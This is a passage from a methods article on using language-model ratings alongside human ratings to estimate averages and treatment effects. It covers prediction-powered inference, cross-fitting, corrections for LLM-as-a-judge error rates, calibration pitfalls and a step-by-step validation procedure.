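| 0.3 | 218 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 182 |
| 0.7 | 361 | 286 |
| 0.9 | 759 | 667 |

Adding more model ratings soon helps very little. An unlimited number would raise the figure for ρ = 0.7 only from 361 to 392. Chen and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a model cuts the number of human judgments needed by a fraction of about ρ², which is roughly half at a correlation of 0.7 and 9% at 0.3.

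With a weight of 1, a weakly correlated model makes the estimate worse than the 200 human ratings alone. The best weight avoids this, but the researcher has to estimate it from the same small human sample. Mani and colleagues show that the weighted estimate is better than the human average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human ratings, assuming that ratings are normally distributed and model ratings are practically unlimited. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 human ratings and 0.07 for 200.

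They also show that using the same ratings to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is cross-fitting, which uses each half of the human sample to choose the weight for the other half. Cross-fitting raises the threshold somewhat, to 0.35 for 20 ratings and 0.10 for 200.

### Correcting a treatment effect

For an experiment, the researcher corrects the average in each condition separately and then subtracts one from the other. Let *M* be the model's average in a condition and *G* the average human rating minus the average model rating on the items judged by both. With a weight of 1, the estimated effect is

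$$(M_1+G_1)-(M_0+G_0)$$

In the invented headline ratings from the first section, the model averages 4 without a credibility label and 6 with one, while people average 4.5 and 5. The human averages differ from the model's by +0.5 and −1. Adding these gaps to the model's averages gives a corrected effect of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, which matches the human effect. Applying one average gap to both conditions would shift both averages by the same amount and leave the effect at 2. Estimating an interaction requires a separate gap for each group in each condition, so the human sample has to include every group in every condition.

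The correction can make a model useful even if the model's own estimate has the wrong sign. One model in the earlier calculations had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings overall and 0.97 within each condition, but showed an effect of −0.2 instead of +0.4. With 200 human ratings and 2,000 further model ratings per condition, the corrected estimate would be right on average and as precise as one from about 1,385 people per condition. The 95% interval would shrink from ±0.39 with the human ratings alone to ±0.15.

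Ratings from the model with a correlation of 0.45 gave the correct effect on their own, but they are so noisy that adding them to the human ratings would raise the effective sample size only from 200 to 244. The correlation determines how much precision the model adds. The combined estimate is valid because it includes human ratings from each condition.

Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, tried such corrections on two experiments with 600 participants each. The experiments tested whether people were more likely to choose organ donation or green energy if it was the default. GPT-5.4 read a long profile of each participant and predicted their choice under both conditions. Every participant had also made a real choice, so the predictions only adjusted for chance differences between the two groups.

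| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within conditions | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Effect, people only | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Effect, comparing real choices with predicted ones | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Change in variance, weight of 1 | +36% | +8% |
| Change in variance, regression adjustment | −2% | −14% |

The third row shows the estimates without a correction. The researchers compared each person's real choice with the model's prediction for that person in the other condition, and both effects came out with the wrong sign. In the last row, the model's prediction is an extra variable in an ordinary regression, which sets the prediction's weight automatically. This improved the green energy estimate as much as adding about 95 participants would have, and the organ donation estimate as much as adding about 13.

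Other information about participants can be more useful than a model's predictions. In an experiment on a search algorithm with 5,000 users, adjusting for each user's past purchases or similar actions reduced the variance by 15.5%. Adjusting for the model's prediction reduced it by 1.3%, and using both reduced it by 16.4%. Arbour and colleagues still recommend including model predictions, because the regression adjustment requires few resources and does practically no harm when the predictions are uninformative.

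### Which correlation counts

The relevant correlation is between single responses within a condition, and it is usually much lower than the correlations between item averages in norming studies. Averaging removes the differences between people, which are part of the variance to be predicted here. If a model gives each item one rating, its correlation with single human ratings is roughly its correlation with the item averages times the square root of the share of variance that lies between items. If that share is a quarter, a model that correlates at 0.9 with item averages correlates at 0.45 with single ratings. In the example with 200 people, its ratings would raise the effective sample size to 245, compared with 759 if the correlation with single ratings were 0.9.

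In many experiments, everyone in a condition answers the same question, so there are no differences between items to predict. Ahn and colleagues' simulated participants had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average answers, but explained only 4.4% of the variance in individuals' deviations from those averages, a correlation of about 0.21. A correlation of 0.77 would give an effective sample size of 434, while one of 0.21 would give 208.

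If people rate both versions of each item, the relevant correlation is between the human and model differences in ratings across the two versions. For the sentence pairs in Amouyal and colleagues' study, this correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for individual sentences. By the rule of thumb, using a model with a correlation of 0.31 reduces the number of human judgments needed by about 10%, rather than the 62% implied by 0.79.

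Gains have been small in practice too. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating people as the gold standard and model predictions as possibly informative additions. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula for an average, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between item averages, also for moral judgments but with different materials. Another project used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

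Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains when a model scores texts, because human judgments of a text are usually less noisy than people's own opinions or choices. Within each group in the literacy trial, ChatGPT's scores for individual essays correlated with human scores at about 0.6. If people had scored a random 600 essays per group, combining their scores with ChatGPT's scores for the rest would have given an estimate as precise as one from about 830 human scores per group. This calculation ignores similarities between pupils at the same school.

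### Selected documents and models of the error

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a close relative for collections of documents. The researcher chooses which documents people will label and records each document's probability of selection, π. The analysis then replaces the label of every document with

$$\tilde{y}=\hat{y}+\frac{R}{\pi}(y-\hat{y})$$

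where *R* is 1 if people labeled the document and 0 otherwise. If a document had a 10% chance of selection, its error counts ten times, because it stands for nine similar documents that people didn't label. The researcher can therefore select more documents of a rare or difficult kind without biasing the result. With equal probabilities, the average of these values is the same as the prediction-powered estimate with a weight of 1.

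Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 classification tasks. The bias was low, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, unlike the intervals in their simulation with uncorrected labels. In the study of "LLM hacking", 100 human labels controlled false positives better than 100,000 model labels.

Plug-in correction instead builds a model of the error from the cases that both humans and the language model judged. Ludwig and colleagues predict the error for each input from its characteristics and subtract it from the language model's rating. Others fit a line that converts model ratings into expected human ones. The accuracy of the result depends on this error model. A single line fitted to both conditions can leave much of the error in a treatment effect, as it did with the invented headline ratings.

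### Correcting yes-or-no judges

When a model judges whether answers are correct, the researcher can use its two error rates. Sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If it accepts a share *p* of all answers, the estimated share of correct ones is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer this formula, which dates from 1978, because it still works if the human-labeled set contains a different share of correct answers from the set being evaluated. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 75% of the labeled answers are correct, its two kinds of error cancel, so the average gap between its labels and the human labels is zero. If only 50% of the new answers are correct, the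 judge accepts 60% of them. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 would leave the estimate at 60%, but the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The formula requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

The formula's estimate can also be less precise than one from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to improve on the human labels, even if it judges an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

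### Sharing one calibration between two systems

Researchers comparing two systems can use fewer human labels by estimating the judge's error rates once and applying them to both. This fails if the judge is more accurate on one system's answers. In Schultzberg's example, a product improved from 63% to 65% good answers, but the judge's uncorrected scores showed a slight decline. Correcting both versions with the old version's error rates still gives a decline, from 63% to 62.7%. Using separate error rates for each version gives the correct 63% and 65%.

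Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two larger models judged the answers.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
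| One calibration for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate calibration, weighted prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Sharing the calibration made the error much worse, and the 95% intervals lay far from zero with the wrong sign. The formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*, a measure of the judge's quality, so a low *J* magnifies any mismatch. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Separate calibration restored the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead, so correction doesn't fully compensate for a judge this poor.

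Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration, but a shared calibration can still give wrong results when there is no clear difference. On math questions, where the two models were practically tied, neither judge's *J* differed significantly between them, yet the shared calibration put Gemma significantly behind. The equivalent mistake in an experiment is to estimate a model's error in the control condition and apply it to the treated one.

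### Limits of calibration

People must judge a random sample of the cases in the analysis, or a sample with known selection probabilities. If they rate only the headlines that are easiest to judge, the gap between human and model ratings on those headlines is a poor guide to the gap on the rest. When a model simulates participants, their descriptions must come from the same population as the human sample. Researchers can't use students' answers to correct a simulation of retired people unless they can adjust for the differences between the groups. They also need new human judgments when they use a new set of items, a new treatment or an updated model.

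People's inconsistency also limits the gains. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, only 61% of the variance in individual deviations was stable over about four weeks. Even a model that perfectly predicted the stable differences would raise the effective sample size from 200 to about 450.

The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) plans a study with a budget of $5,000, where each human response costs $5 and each model prediction costs one cent. The simulated model predicts human responses fairly well, but the best plan still spends most of the budget, $4,850, on 970 people. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people and no model.

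A calibrated estimate can also be far from the truth. In the simulated pilot data behind that plan, the true effect was 0.3, and data from 200 people alone gave an estimate of 0.50. Adding model predictions for those people and another 1,000 gave 0.18 with a narrower interval, though both intervals contained the true value. Hullman and colleagues point out that a human sample large enough to estimate the model's error reliably may be large enough to answer the question without the model.

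### Validating a planned study

Van Loon and Kanopka recommend starting with a pilot study that collects both human and model responses. Together with the other results above, this suggests the following procedure:

1. **Define the comparison.** Specify the population, the items, the conditions and any interactions of interest, and decide how large an error in the effect would matter.
2. **Run a pilot in every condition.** Collect human and model judgments of the same cases, and use them to choose the model and prompt. Calculate the correlation between single responses within each condition, or between differences if people judge both versions of an item.
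3. **Decide whether the model is worth using.** To detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 with 80% power, an experiment needs about 390 human responses per condition. With plenty of model judgments, a correlation of 0.3 reduces this to about 355, and one of 0.7 to about 200. If the saving is small, use people alone.
4. **Fix the model, prompt and analysis.** Preregister them before collecting the main data. Use new human responses for the main estimate, since a prompt chosen on the pilot data may fit those responses unusually well.
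5. **Sample at random within each condition.** Record the selection probabilities if they differ, and make sure that every group in an interaction has enough human responses.
6. **Correct each condition separately.** Estimate the weights by cross-fitting or use regression adjustment, and calculate intervals that include the uncertainty in the correction.
7. **Report three estimates.** Give the effect from people alone, from the model alone and from the two combined, along with the average human–model gap in each condition and its interval. If the study has no human responses, present its results as hypotheses to test.
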